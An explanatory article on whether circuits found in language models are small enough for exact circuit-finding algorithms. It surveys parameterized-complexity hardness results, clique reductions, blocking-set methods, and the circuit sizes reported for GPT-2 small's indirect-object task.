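# Are the circuits found in language models small enough for exact circuit-finding algorithms?

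## Circuits, hard problems and small parameters

Circuit discovery is the search for the part of a neural network that produces a particular behaviour, such as the part of a language model that supplies the right name at the end of a sentence. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies what networks do by examining their internal computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as evaluating, predicting and controlling how models behave. Researchers usually want the part to be small because a small mechanism is easier to read and test.

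Finding the smallest circuit is hard in the technical sense. Nobody knows an algorithm that handles every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Some hard problems become manageable when one particular quantity is small, even if the rest of the input is large. Circuits in language models often look small. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes them as often including less than 5% of a model's connections. Whether this helps an exact algorithm depends on which quantity is small and how much computation each step of the algorithm takes.

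### A transformer as a graph of units

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer consists of simple artificial neurons and processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

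*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a way that suits the search for circuits. Each token position has a running total called the residual stream. Every head and every MLP layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. A contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 11 directly.

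One can draw a language model as a computational graph, which is a set of units with an edge wherever one unit's output can enter another unit's input. The analyst chooses what counts as a unit. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that circuit researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so its graph has 144 units if only heads count, and tens of thousands if every neuron in the MLP layers counts. A circuit is a subset of the graph that researchers think is responsible for a behaviour.

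An analyst tests such a claim by switching off everything outside the circuit and checking what the circuit can still do. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small using the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". If someone suspects that ten heads produce this answer, the test is to switch off the other 134 and see whether the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

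Researchers disable a unit by ablating it, which means replacing its output with something uninformative. Zero is the obvious replacement, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it, perhaps because later units depend on the average output of earlier ones and go wrong without it. They instead used the unit's average output over sentences of the same pattern with three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name appears in a certain position but removes which name it is. Other researchers substitute the unit's output on one particular different prompt.

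Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour when everything else in the model is ablated. In the Mary and John task, it is usually measured using the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on this measure over 100,000 sentences and prefers the right name in 99.3% of them, so a circuit that scores near 3.56 is faithful on those sentences under the form of ablation used. The circuit's score may change with different sentences or replacement values. An evaluation tests one candidate circuit by running the ablated model on a set of prompts, and a search algorithm's work can be measured by the number of evaluations it makes.

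### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 2^144 subsets, about 2 × 10^43, which is too many to evaluate one by one. But a problem with a huge number of candidates can still be easy. A list of a thousand numbers has more than 10^2500 possible orderings, and a laptop finds the sorted one almost instantly because the structure of the problem lets the algorithm skip nearly all the others. The difficulty of circuit discovery depends on whether it has a similar kind of structure.

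*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy network that shows how a search for circuits can go wrong if it starts from the whole network and deletes units one by one, keeping each deletion that does no harm. The network has two input bits, x1 and x2, and six units that each pass on one bit. Unit 1 passes on x2. Units 2 and 3 both pass on x1. Units 4 and 5 both pass on a 1 when x1 and x2 differ, and unit 6 always passes on 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of units pass on a 1. Units 2 and 3 cancel each other, as do units 4 and 5, so the output always equals x2.

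A simple search deletes one unit at a time, so that the deleted unit contributes nothing. It can remove unit 6, but after that, deleting any single unit changes the output for some input, so the search stops with five units. Unit 1 alone computes x2, but the search misses this circuit because finding it would have required removing units in pairs that cancel. Units 2 and 4 together also compute x2, though neither does so alone. That pair is a minimal circuit, one from which nothing can be removed, but it is twice the size of the minimum circuit, the smallest in the network.

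Complexity theory makes precise the suspicion that no cleverer procedure will always avoid such traps. It counts an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n^2 or n^3. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, whether or not one can be found that fast. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP, including many for which people have sought one for decades without success. The conjecture that no such algorithm exists, written P ≠ NP, is unproved, and almost every claim about hardness relies on it or on a similar conjecture.

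If a problem is NP-hard, then no algorithm solves it quickly on all inputs, assuming P ≠ NP. The inputs people care about may still share some feature that makes them easy.

### When a small parameter helps

Parameterized complexity studies such features. It considers both the input size n and a second number k, called the parameter, which might be the size of the solution or some measure of how tangled the input is. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where c is a constant that does not depend on k. The function f may grow arbitrarily fast, but it depends only on k, so the running time is polynomial in n for any fixed k.

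The standard example is vertex cover, the task of finding k vertices in a graph of n vertices that together touch every edge. *Parameterized Algorithms*, a textbook by Lokshtanov, Marx and colleagues, presents it as the problem of a doorman who may turn away at most k guests and wants no two enemies left inside. Trying every set of k guests would take far too long. But at least one guest in any pair of enemies has to stay out, so the doorman can pick a pair, try excluding one of them, and try excluding the other if that fails. Each choice uses up one of the k refusals, so the tree of choices is at most k levels deep and has at most 2^k branches.

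On a graph of 1,000 vertices with k = 20, that comes to about a million branches. Simple preprocessing keeps the work per branch to roughly n · k steps. It leaves out any guest with more than k enemies, since inviting that guest would mean leaving out all of those enemies, which is more than the k allowed. The whole computation takes about 2 × 10^10 steps, or about twenty seconds at a billion steps a second. The same graph has about 3 × 10^41 subsets of 20 vertices, and checking them all at a billion subsets a second would take about 10^25 years.

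| Vertices | k | Branches (2^k) | Subsets of k vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | about 1,000 | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 20 | about 1 million | 3.4 × 10^41 |
| 2,000 | 20 | about 1 million | 3.9 × 10^47 |

The last row is the most relevant to growing networks. Doubling the graph doubles the work in each branch without changing the number of branches, but it multiplies the number of subsets by about a million.

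For some problems, no known algorithm is fundamentally better than checking every subset. One is the clique problem, which is to find k vertices that all have edges to one another. The branching trick fails here because a missing edge between two vertices shows only that they cannot both belong to the clique. Both may lie outside it, so excluding one of them need not bring the search closer to its end. Checking every subset of k vertices takes time of the order of n^k. This is polynomial for any fixed k, so NP-hardness results do not apply when k is fixed, but the exponent grows with k. At k = 20 on 1,000 vertices, there are about 3 × 10^41 subsets to check.

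A problem is W[1]-hard for a given parameter if a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would yield one for clique. Since nobody has found such an algorithm for clique, and theorists believe that there is none, W[1]-hardness is strong evidence that the exponent of n must grow with k. Under a standard assumption about logical satisfiability, no algorithm for clique can reduce the exponent in n^k by more than a constant factor.

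So how much a small k helps depends on the form of the running time. When k is 20, an algorithm that takes 2^k · n^c steps is slow but feasible. One that takes n^k steps would need 10^60 of them on a graph of a thousand vertices, which is infeasible, and the number grows with every vertex added.

The label applies to a problem paired with a particular parameter. Clique is W[1]-hard when k is the size of the clique, but Lokshtanov and colleagues point out that it is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the largest number of neighbours of any vertex. If nobody in town has more than 20 friends, a clique of the same size becomes easy to find, because one can take each person in turn and try every subset of that person's friends, at most 2^20 subsets per person.

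Some problems also stay hard when a parameter is as small as it could sensibly be. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines how hard it is to compute various explanations of decisions made by a vote among simpler models. Several types of explanation take only polynomial time to compute when the vote is among a few decision trees. With linear models, which many people regard as a prime example of interpretable models, the problem is already intractable when there are two.

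### How small is small enough

Even for a fixed-parameter tractable problem, no single cutoff determines whether k is small, partly because that depends on f. The definition allows both f(k) = 2^k and f(k) = k!, but at k = 20 the first is about a million and the second is about 2 × 10^18.

Whether a parameter is small enough depends just as much on how long each step takes. In the vertex cover example, a step is an elementary operation that takes about a billionth of a second, so 2^40 steps take eighteen minutes. In circuit discovery, the natural step is an evaluation, which runs the ablated model over a batch of prompts. If one evaluation takes a second, 2^20 of them take twelve days and 2^30 take thirty-four years. Parallel hardware shortens these times, but each doubling of the hardware only allows k to increase by one in the same time. With the same f, a parameter of 30 could therefore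 be trivial in one application and impractical in another.

### Where the question comes from

Complexity theorists studied neural networks before anyone applied these tools to circuits. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines how hard it is to explain a model's decision in terms of its input, for example by finding the smallest set of features that determines the decision. It uses parameterized complexity to show that some of these problems are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones.

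Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) moved the analysis from inputs to internal parts in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*. They challenged a folk belief in the cognitive sciences that artificial networks should be easier to take apart than brains because researchers can read every weight and disturb every neuron. They proved that basic circuit-finding questions are intractable even with that access, since a researcher who can run any experiment still can't run an astronomical number of them.

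*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, ICLR 2025) gives a longer treatment. It formalises a range of questions about circuits and analyses them in terms of the network's depth, width, number of input and output neurons, and largest weight and bias, along with the corresponding quantities for the circuit. In the central problem, finding a small circuit that reproduces the model's output, circuit size plays the same role as clique size in the clique problem, so a small circuit alone is not enough to give a fixed-parameter algorithm.

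The problem can still be tractable in real applications if theorists can identify the parameters responsible for the hardness and those parameters stay small there. Theory alone cannot establish that they stay small. Adolfi and colleagues therefore called for experimenters to report regularities that suggest parameters worth analysing, and to test whether the parameters that theory singles out "can be kept small in practice". The textbook by Lokshtanov and colleagues sets the same two conditions for any useful parameter. An algorithm must confine the combinatorial explosion to it, and there must be some reason to believe that it is small in the intended application.

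Whether circuits are small enough for exact algorithms matters to researchers who want a guarantee that no smaller circuit exists. A heuristic may return a faithful circuit of thirty attention heads when a different one of twelve, perhaps working on another principle, would also be faithful. To exclude that possibility, someone has to rule out every smaller candidate, by search or by proof. Much interpretability work doesn't need this guarantee. A researcher who wants a hypothesis about how a model completes a sentence can use a fast heuristic and check the resulting circuit on some prompts.

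Agreement on a sample of prompts is also weak assurance. Hadad and colleagues found in small vision networks that even infinitesimal changes to the input could break the faithfulness of circuits chosen by sampling. They instead give the full network and the circuit the same input and use a verification program to prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance over an entire continuous region of inputs. Each proof may take far more computation than running the model on a few prompts, so a search that requires one at every step can complete far fewer steps with the same computation.

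## Which parameters make circuit queries tractable

Adolfi and colleagues proved their theorems for multilayer perceptrons, networks made entirely of the simple neurons found in a transformer's MLP layers. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives from the previous layer by its weights, then adds up the products and a constant called its bias. It outputs the total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The output neurons replace any positive total with 1, so the network's output is a string of bits, often just one.

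A circuit consists of individual neurons, always including the input and output neurons, and the connections among them. Neurons outside the circuit are ablated with zeros, so they contribute nothing. The central query, called the bounded local sufficient circuit problem, is to find a circuit C of at most u neurons with C(x) = M(x) for a given network M, input x and number u, or to report that none exists. An algorithm that did this quickly for every u could also find the minimum circuit, by lowering u until the search failed.

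"Local" means that the circuit and the model have to agree only on the given input, while "global" means that they have to agree on every possible input. Even the local version is hard, although it requires agreement on only one bit for one input.

### From cliques to circuits

The proof uses a reduction, which translates the clique problem into the circuit problem. The reduction turns any graph and any number k into a network that has a circuit of a certain size exactly when the graph has a clique of k vertices, or k-clique. A fast algorithm for finding circuits could therefore be used to find cliques quickly.

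The network has four layers. A single input neuron outputs 1 and feeds one neuron for each vertex of the graph, and each vertex neuron also outputs 1. The third layer has one neuron for each edge. An edge neuron adds the outputs of its two endpoints and has a bias of −1, so its total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if both endpoints are in the circuit, and 0 if only one is. The output neuron adds up the edge neurons and has a bias of −(k(k−1)/2 − 1). Since k vertices form k(k−1)/2 pairs, this bias keeps the output at 0 until that many edge neurons are on.

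The whole network outputs 1 if the graph has at least k(k−1)/2 edges. A graph with fewer edges cannot contain a k-clique, so we can ignore that case.

The size limit is u = k(k−1)/2 + k + 2, which includes the input and output neurons. To output 1, a circuit needs at least k(k−1)/2 edge neurons with both endpoints present, which leaves room for at most k vertex neurons. Fewer than k vertices cannot have that many edges among them, and k vertices can only if every pair is joined by an edge. A circuit within the limit must therefore contain the neurons for the vertices and edges of a k-clique. Conversely, if the graph has a k-clique, those neurons and the input and output neurons form a circuit of size u.

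For example, let k be 3 and let the graph be a triangle with a tail, with vertices A, B, C, D and E and edges AB, AC, BC, CD and DE. The network has 5 + 5 + 2 = 12 neurons, and its output bias is −2. When no neurons are removed, all five edge neurons are on and the total is 5 − 2 = 3, so the network outputs 1. The limit is 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 neurons. Keeping the neurons for A, B, C and the three edges between them stays within this limit and gives a total of 3 − 2 = 1.

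The edges BC, CD and DE would also supply three edge neurons, but they touch four vertices, so this circuit needs nine neurons. Leaving out E saves one neuron but turns off the neuron for DE, so the total drops to 2 − 2 = 0.

If the edge AE replaces AB, the network still has 12 neurons and still outputs 1, but the graph no longer has a triangle. Any three of its edges touch at least four vertices, so the smallest circuit has nine neurons. Telling whether the smallest circuit has eight or nine neurons therefore means checking whether the graph contains a triangle. Checking for a triangle is easy, but no known method of checking for cliques stays practical when the cliques are large.

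### Why a small circuit is not enough

The constructed networks have four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1, however large the graph is. The output bias, the circuit's size and the circuit's width (the number of neurons in its widest layer) depend only on k. Adolfi and colleagues could therefore treat twelve quantities as parameters at once. Five are the model's depth, number of input neurons, number of output neurons, largest weight and largest bias. The other seven are the same five quantities measured on the circuit, plus the circuit's width and size.

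Suppose an algorithm solved the circuit problem in time f · n^c, where c is a constant and f depends only on these twelve numbers. On the constructed networks, all twelve are constants or functions of k, so the algorithm would solve clique in time that is polynomial apart from a factor that depends only on k. Clique would then be fixed-parameter tractable, which theorists believe it is not. The circuit problem is therefore W[1]-hard when parameterized by all twelve together.

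The problem is also W[1]-hard for any subset of the twelve parameters. An algorithm whose running time grew steeply only with the circuit's size would also be a fixed-parameter algorithm for all twelve, which the theorem rules out. So limiting the circuit's size does not give a fixed-parameter algorithm, even in a shallow network with tiny weights.

The list cannot include the model's width, which grows with the graph. The second layer needs a neuron for every vertex and the third a neuron for every edge. The problem is hard because a small circuit lies among many neurons that look just like the ones in it.

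The same network settles the global version, because its only other possible input is 0, and every circuit outputs 0 on that input, as the whole network does.

The theorem's reduction does not rule out an algorithm whose exponent grows with the square root of the circuit's size. Such an algorithm would be much faster than trying every subset of that size, but still not fixed-parameter tractable. The reduction leaves this possibility open because it turns a k-clique into a circuit of roughly k²/2 neurons, so a circuit of 26 neurons, for instance, can encode a clique of only six.

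### When the whole network is small

The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the total number of neurons, n, because an algorithm can try all 2^n subsets of neurons and run each one on the input. It is also tractable in depth and width together, because their product is at least n. For example, a network of four layers with at most five neurons each has at most 20 neurons, so the algorithm tries at most about a million subsets.

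This satisfies the definition but helps little, because the parameter is the size of the network itself, and GPT-2 small has far too many neurons for such a search. Limiting depth alone does not help, because the clique networks have only four layers. The theorems do not resolve the case where width is a parameter and depth is not.

### Removing, patching and counting

Researchers also look for a few neurons whose removal changes the model's output. Adolfi and colleagues show that this problem is also W[1]-hard when the parameters are the size of the removed set and the model's depth, numbers of inputs and outputs, largest weight and largest bias. The problem is hard even though it seems easier than finding neurons that reproduce the output on their own, since the rest of the network stays in place.

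The proof again uses clique, but adds a layer before the vertex neurons. Each vertex neuron receives +1 from one neuron and −2 from another, so it starts at 0. Removing the neuron with the negative connection raises it to 1. The intact network outputs 0, and removing k neurons changes the output to 1 only if it raises k vertex neurons whose vertices form a clique. The same idea works for clamping, where the analyst holds some neurons at a fixed value, but that proof needs only one hidden layer.

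Patching is closer to how researchers study language models. The analyst runs the model on an input x and looks for a few neurons that would change the output to the one for another input y if they were given the values they had on y. Finding such a set of neurons is W[2]-hard when the size of the set is among the parameters. W[2] contains W[1], and theorists believe it is larger, so the evidence against a fixed-parameter algorithm is at least as strong as for a W[1]-hard problem.

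The reduction is from dominating set, which asks for k vertices such that every other vertex has an edge to at least one of them. The network has a vertex neuron and a neighbourhood neuron for each vertex, and all of them are on for input x. A neighbourhood neuron turns off when a patch changes the vertex neuron for its own vertex or for any neighbour. The output changes only when all the neighbourhood neurons are off. Patching a neighbourhood neuron directly turns off only that one, so it never does better than patching the vertex neuron for the same vertex. So k patches are enough to change the output exactly when some k vertices dominate the graph.

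One detail of the published proof needs repair, because the theorem includes the largest bias among its parameters but the biases in the construction grow with the graph. If the two inputs are swapped, so that the vertex neurons are 0 on x and 1 on y, every later neuron can have a bias of 1 and incoming weights of −1. The biases then stay constant, and the rest of the argument still holds.

A necessary circuit is a set of neurons that shares at least one member with every sufficient circuit, so intervening on it affects the behaviour even if the model has backup circuits. Finding a small one is as hard as the hitting set problem, which involves picking a few elements that include at least one from each of many given sets.

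Counting circuits is also hard. In the clique network, each k-clique corresponds to exactly one circuit of the permitted size, so counting those circuits means counting k-cliques. A count would help someone running a heuristic search, because the search is more likely to find a good circuit if there are many.

### Checking a set of neurons already in hand

Some questions get easier when they concern only a small set of neurons. Given a set H of neurons and a number k, the circuit robustness problem is to decide whether the model's output on a given input stays the same no matter which k or fewer neurons in H are removed. If H is the entire network, this is the ablation problem with the yes and no answers exchanged, and it is equally hard. If H is small, one can test all its subsets. There are 2^|H| of them, where |H| is the number of neurons in H, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable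 with |H| as the parameter.

Here the parameter can stay small while the model grows. A larger model makes each evaluation slower but does not increase the number of evaluations. A set of 15 neurons has 32,768 subsets, which take about nine hours to test at one second per evaluation. Limiting how many neurons can be removed at once reduces the work further. For a set of 30 neurons, testing every removal of up to three takes 4,525 evaluations, or about an hour and a quarter, while testing all subsets would take about thirty-four years.

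If H is a known circuit, this check shows whether the rest of the model can compensate when parts of H fail. Running each subset of H with everything else ablated would also show whether a smaller part of the circuit is enough. Neither procedure can rule out a smaller circuit elsewhere in the network, because that would require searching outside H.

The global version of the robustness check also has to cover every input, and a network with m binary input neurons has 2^m possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the check is tractable when m is a second parameter, because this bounds the number of inputs to test.

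### Finding a quasi-minimal circuit by binary search

The problem also becomes easier if we require only a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal makes it insufficient. It may contain any number of other neurons that do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues show that one can always find such a circuit in polynomial time.

The algorithm begins by putting the neurons in some order. If they were removed one at a time in that order, the network's output would start out right and end up wrong, so at some step it must change from right to wrong. The circuit that remains just before that step is sufficient, and the neuron removed at that step is its breaking point.

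Binary search finds such a step without trying all of them. The algorithm first tests the network with the first half of the neurons removed. If the output is still right, a change from right to wrong must occur in the second half of the sequence; otherwise, one must occur in the first half. Each test halves the range until it contains a single removal that changes the output from right to wrong. The search takes about ten tests for 1,000 neurons and about sixteen for 40,000.

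In the triangle example, ten of the twelve neurons can be removed. Suppose the order is E, D, DE, CD, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC.

1. With the first five removed, only the edge neuron BC is on and the output is 0, so the change lies among the first five removals.
2. With two removed, the triangle is intact and the output is 1.
3. With three removed, the output is still 1.
4. With four removed, it is still 1.

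The search stops because four removals work and five do not. It returns the eight neurons of the triangle circuit, with A as the breaking point. This is the minimum circuit, but only because of the removal order. If C comes first, removing it leaves only AB and DE on, and the output is already wrong after one removal. The search then returns all twelve neurons, with C as the breaking point. The entire network counts as a quasi-minimal circuit, so the guarantee does not limit the circuit's size.

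A better order can give smaller circuits, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing it with gradients, which estimate how much each neuron affects the output. The same search works for patching, where the analyst patches more and more neurons until the output changes to the desired one.

The search only has to run the model with certain units removed, so it works as well on attention heads as on a perceptron's neurons. The same is true of testing all subsets of a small set H. The hardness proofs, however, are about perceptrons and their neurons.

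The table lists the main results of Adolfi and colleagues. "Model limits" means the model's depth, numbers of input and output neurons, largest weight and largest bias. "Circuit limits" means the same quantities for the circuit, plus its width and size. The prefix "co" means that yes and no answers are swapped, and #W[1] is the counterpart of W[1] for counting problems.

| Query | Parameters | Given inputs (local) | All inputs (global) |
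|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of bounded size | model limits and circuit limits | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Sufficient circuit of bounded size | total neurons, or model depth and width | fixed-parameter tractable | fixed-parameter tractable |
| Number of sufficient circuits of bounded size | model limits and circuit limits | #W[1]-hard | #W[1]-hard |
| Minimal sufficient circuit of any size | none | open | open |
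| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | none | polynomial time | open |
| Ablation: a small set whose removal changes the output | set size and model limits | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Clamping: a small set to hold at a fixed value | set size and model limits, without the number of inputs | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Patching: a small set to give values from another input | set size and model limits, without the number of inputs | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard |
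| Quasi-minimal patching | none | polynomial time | open |
| Necessary circuit of bounded size | set size and model limits, without the largest bias | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Robustness to removing k neurons from H | k and model limits | coW[1]-hard | coW[1]-hard |
| Robustness to removing k neurons from H | size of H | fixed-parameter tractable | open |
| Robustness to removing k neurons from H | size of H and number of inputs | fixed-parameter tractable | fixed-parameter tractable |

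A circuit from which nothing can be removed always exists, but it is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always find one, even if the circuit can be any size.

### Approximate answers and all possible inputs

Assuming P ≠ NP, Adolfi and colleagues rule out a polynomial-time scheme for finding sufficient circuits within any chosen percentage of the minimum size. The proof is a reduction from vertex cover, and it works only if every neuron in the circuit must lie on a path from input to output. Without that condition, one could drop all the vertex neurons in the construction, since they output 0 on the given input. The result leaves open a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the minimum size.

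The hardness results are stronger for ablation, clamping, patching and necessary circuits. Under the usual assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a constant factor of the smallest, however large the constant. Adolfi and colleagues also sketch an argument against algorithms that may fail on a few inputs, err with small probability, or occasionally run slowly.

The local and global versions differ in how easily one can check an answer. Checking a circuit on one input takes a single run, so the local problem is in NP, and it is also NP-complete. One can therefore translate it efficiently into a logical satisfiability question and give it to a solver, and modern solvers often do well on large instances. The global problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP, because checking even one candidate means considering every input. Theorists believe that problems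 at that level cannot be efficiently translated into a single satisfiability question.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example of how much the range of inputs can matter, though it concerns a classifier's inputs instead of its neurons. A fixed digit classifier reads an image as sixteen blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to determine all of its decisions on 510 held-out images, but it takes fifteen on all 4^16 possible images, about four billion. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two images that get different answers even though they match on the other fourteen retained blocks. Because the classifier is a decision tree, Simas could cover all four billion images without running it on each one.

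### Redundancy as a parameter

Hadad and colleagues extended the theory in 2026 to networks with any kind of unit, including attention heads, and to any test of faithfulness. Binary search needs a number of evaluations that grows with the logarithm of the number of units, n. A single pass that tries to delete each unit once needs n evaluations, and repeating passes until no single unit can be deleted can need up to n². Even after repeated passes, removing two units together might still leave a sufficient circuit, as happened with the cancelling pairs in their toy network.

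A single pass of deletions always ends in a minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotone, meaning that adding units to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. The test is not monotone for the toy network, because unit 1 alone computes the right output but units 1 and 2 together do not.

Hadad and colleagues prove that one demanding kind of test is monotone, meaning that a circuit that passes still passes when units are added to it. The test requires the circuit to match the model whatever values the outside units take, within a range that includes every combination of values they could have, even if those values come from different inputs. Adding a unit to the circuit replaces an arbitrary value in that range with a particular one, and the circuit already had to match the model for that value.

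Finding a minimum circuit can be W[1]-hard even when the test for a circuit is monotone. The clique network is an example. It has no negative weights between neurons, so adding neurons can only raise its output, and if a circuit outputs 1, every circuit that contains it does too.

But monotonicity offers a way to prove that no smaller circuit exists. A blocking set, also called a necessary circuit, is a set of units such that every sufficient circuit contains at least one of them. Hadad and colleagues prove that, for a monotone test, the smallest set containing at least one unit from every blocking set is a minimum circuit. Their algorithm removes each single unit, then each pair, then each triple, and records the removals that break the behaviour as blocking sets. A solver then finds the smallest set that includes a unit from every recorded blocking set.

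The size of that set is a lower bound on the size of any sufficient circuit, so if the set is sufficient, it is a minimum circuit. With 100 units, testing every single unit, pair and triple takes at most 166,750 evaluations. In experiments on small vision networks, some circuits found by ordinary one-by-one deletion matched the lower bound, which proves they were as small as possible.

Blocking sets also suggest a parameter that would make the search fixed-parameter tractable in the number of evaluations. The search branches as it does for vertex cover, starting with no units chosen. As long as the chosen units are not sufficient, the remaining units form a blocking set. The search reduces this set to a minimal one by dropping units whenever the rest still block, which takes at most n evaluations. Any sufficient circuit must contain at least one unit from the minimal set, so the search tries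 adding each of them in turn.

If no minimal blocking set has more than d units, searching for a circuit of k units takes about d^k branches, each needing up to n evaluations. Vertex cover corresponds to d = 2. With d = 3, a circuit of ten units takes about 59,000 branches and a circuit of twenty takes about 3.5 billion.

The number d measures redundancy. If a behaviour has many backups, stopping it requires removing many units, so the minimal blocking sets are large. In the clique network, d grows with the number of edges because the output stays at 1 until nearly all the spare edge neurons are gone. The twelve parameters do not limit d. Adolfi and colleagues point out that redundancy can also help, since a heuristic is more likely to find a circuit when there are many, though these circuits may be competing explanations of the same behaviour.

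All this depends on the test being monotone, and the test that Hadad and colleagues prove monotone is slow because it needs a verification program. On an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, finding a circuit with a proof that it tolerates a range of replacement values took about an hour and a half, while finding one with fixed replacement values took a fraction of a second.

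For transformers, attention heads make such proofs difficult. A head computes how much to attend to each token by multiplying a query vector from the current position with a key vector from that token. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) examines how hard it is to bound a single head's output when its inputs can vary within given ranges. The problem is NP-hard even with two tokens if the query and a key both vary, because the score is then a product of two unknowns. If the query is fixed, the exact bound can be computed in polynomial time for several common kinds of range.

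## Circuit sizes in the indirect object and greater-than studies

Most quoted circuit sizes come from two studies of GPT-2 small. The indirect object study explains how the model completes a sentence about Mary and John, using a circuit of 26 attention heads. The greater-than study explains how the model picks a plausible end year for a war, using a circuit with a total of 11 attention heads and MLP layers. Both groups found their circuits by hand, and other researchers have since used the results to test automatic methods. Both sizes depend on what the researchers counted and what they required of the circuit.

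### Indirect object identification

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues built such sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. A simple procedure completes them all correctly: list the names, cross out any name that occurs twice, and answer with the one left. The circuit they found in GPT-2 small works roughly this way.

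They found the circuit by working backwards from the output with path patching, a method that measures how much one head directly affects certain later units, called receivers. The analyst first runs the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and stores every head's output. The analyst then runs the original again, replacing the tested head's output with the one from the copy and holding every other head's output fixed. The change can now reach the receivers only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. The analyst records the inputs the receivers get, then runs the original once more with those inputs patched in. If the logit difference drops, the receivers depend directly on that head.

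Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Five heads stood out when the receiver was the model's final output, of which three favour the right name and two work against it. They then made the three helpful heads the receivers and found four heads that direct where those three attend. They continued back towards the input and found seven classes of heads in total.

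| Class | Heads in the full circuit | Heads in the naive circuit | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | 2 | at the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | 2 | at the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | 2 | do the same, using the output of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 4 | at the last word, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
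| Name mover | 3 | 3 | copy the name they attend to, normally "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 0 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 0 | copy the name when the name movers are ablated |
| Total | 26 | 13 | |

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup heads. When they ablated all three name movers at once to check for others they had missed, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, using a 2% cutoff on each head's effect that they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, but two copy both names about equally and one favours the wrong name. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

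Each of the 26 heads makes some difference to the circuit. For every head, the researchers found a set of other heads to remove first, after which removing the head itself changes the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's logit difference. Two of the backup heads barely reach this threshold. Removing either one after its set lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

The 26 heads make up 18% of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues also give a much smaller share, 1.1%, by counting each head separately at each token position. Each head in the circuit acts at one position, so the circuit contains 26 of roughly 2,400 head-position pairs. Both percentages are for the same circuit, and the second would be even smaller for longer sentences.

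### Half the heads, and a closer match

With all other heads ablated, the full circuit of 26 heads has a logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovers 87%. Wang and colleagues compared it with a simpler circuit, which they call naive, that leaves out the negative and backup heads, one duplicate token head and two induction heads. The naive circuit has only 13 heads but does better on faithfulness alone, with a gap of just 0.1 from the model.

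Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because they also wanted completeness. A circuit is complete if it and the model still behave alike after any subset of the circuit is removed from both. The naive circuit is incomplete because it does much worse without the name movers, while the model still does well because it has backups that the naive circuit lacks.

The 26-head circuit is not complete either. Testing every subset of heads would have taken too long, so the researchers tested random subsets, whole classes, and subsets chosen by a greedy search to make the circuit and the model disagree. There was little disagreement for the random subsets and whole classes, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference. It found similarly large gaps for the naive circuit. The 26 heads therefore don't match the model's behaviour under every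 ablation, even though 13 heads are enough to match its average score on these sentences.

The naive circuit's close match may be partly luck. Leaving out the negative heads raises the logit difference and leaving out most of the backup heads lowers it, so the two effects can cancel. When Wang and colleagues removed only the two negative heads from the full circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, which is 0.51 above the model's. In these removal tests, the intact circuit's logit difference was 2.62, or 74% of the model's instead of 87%, so the percentage is less certain than the number of heads.

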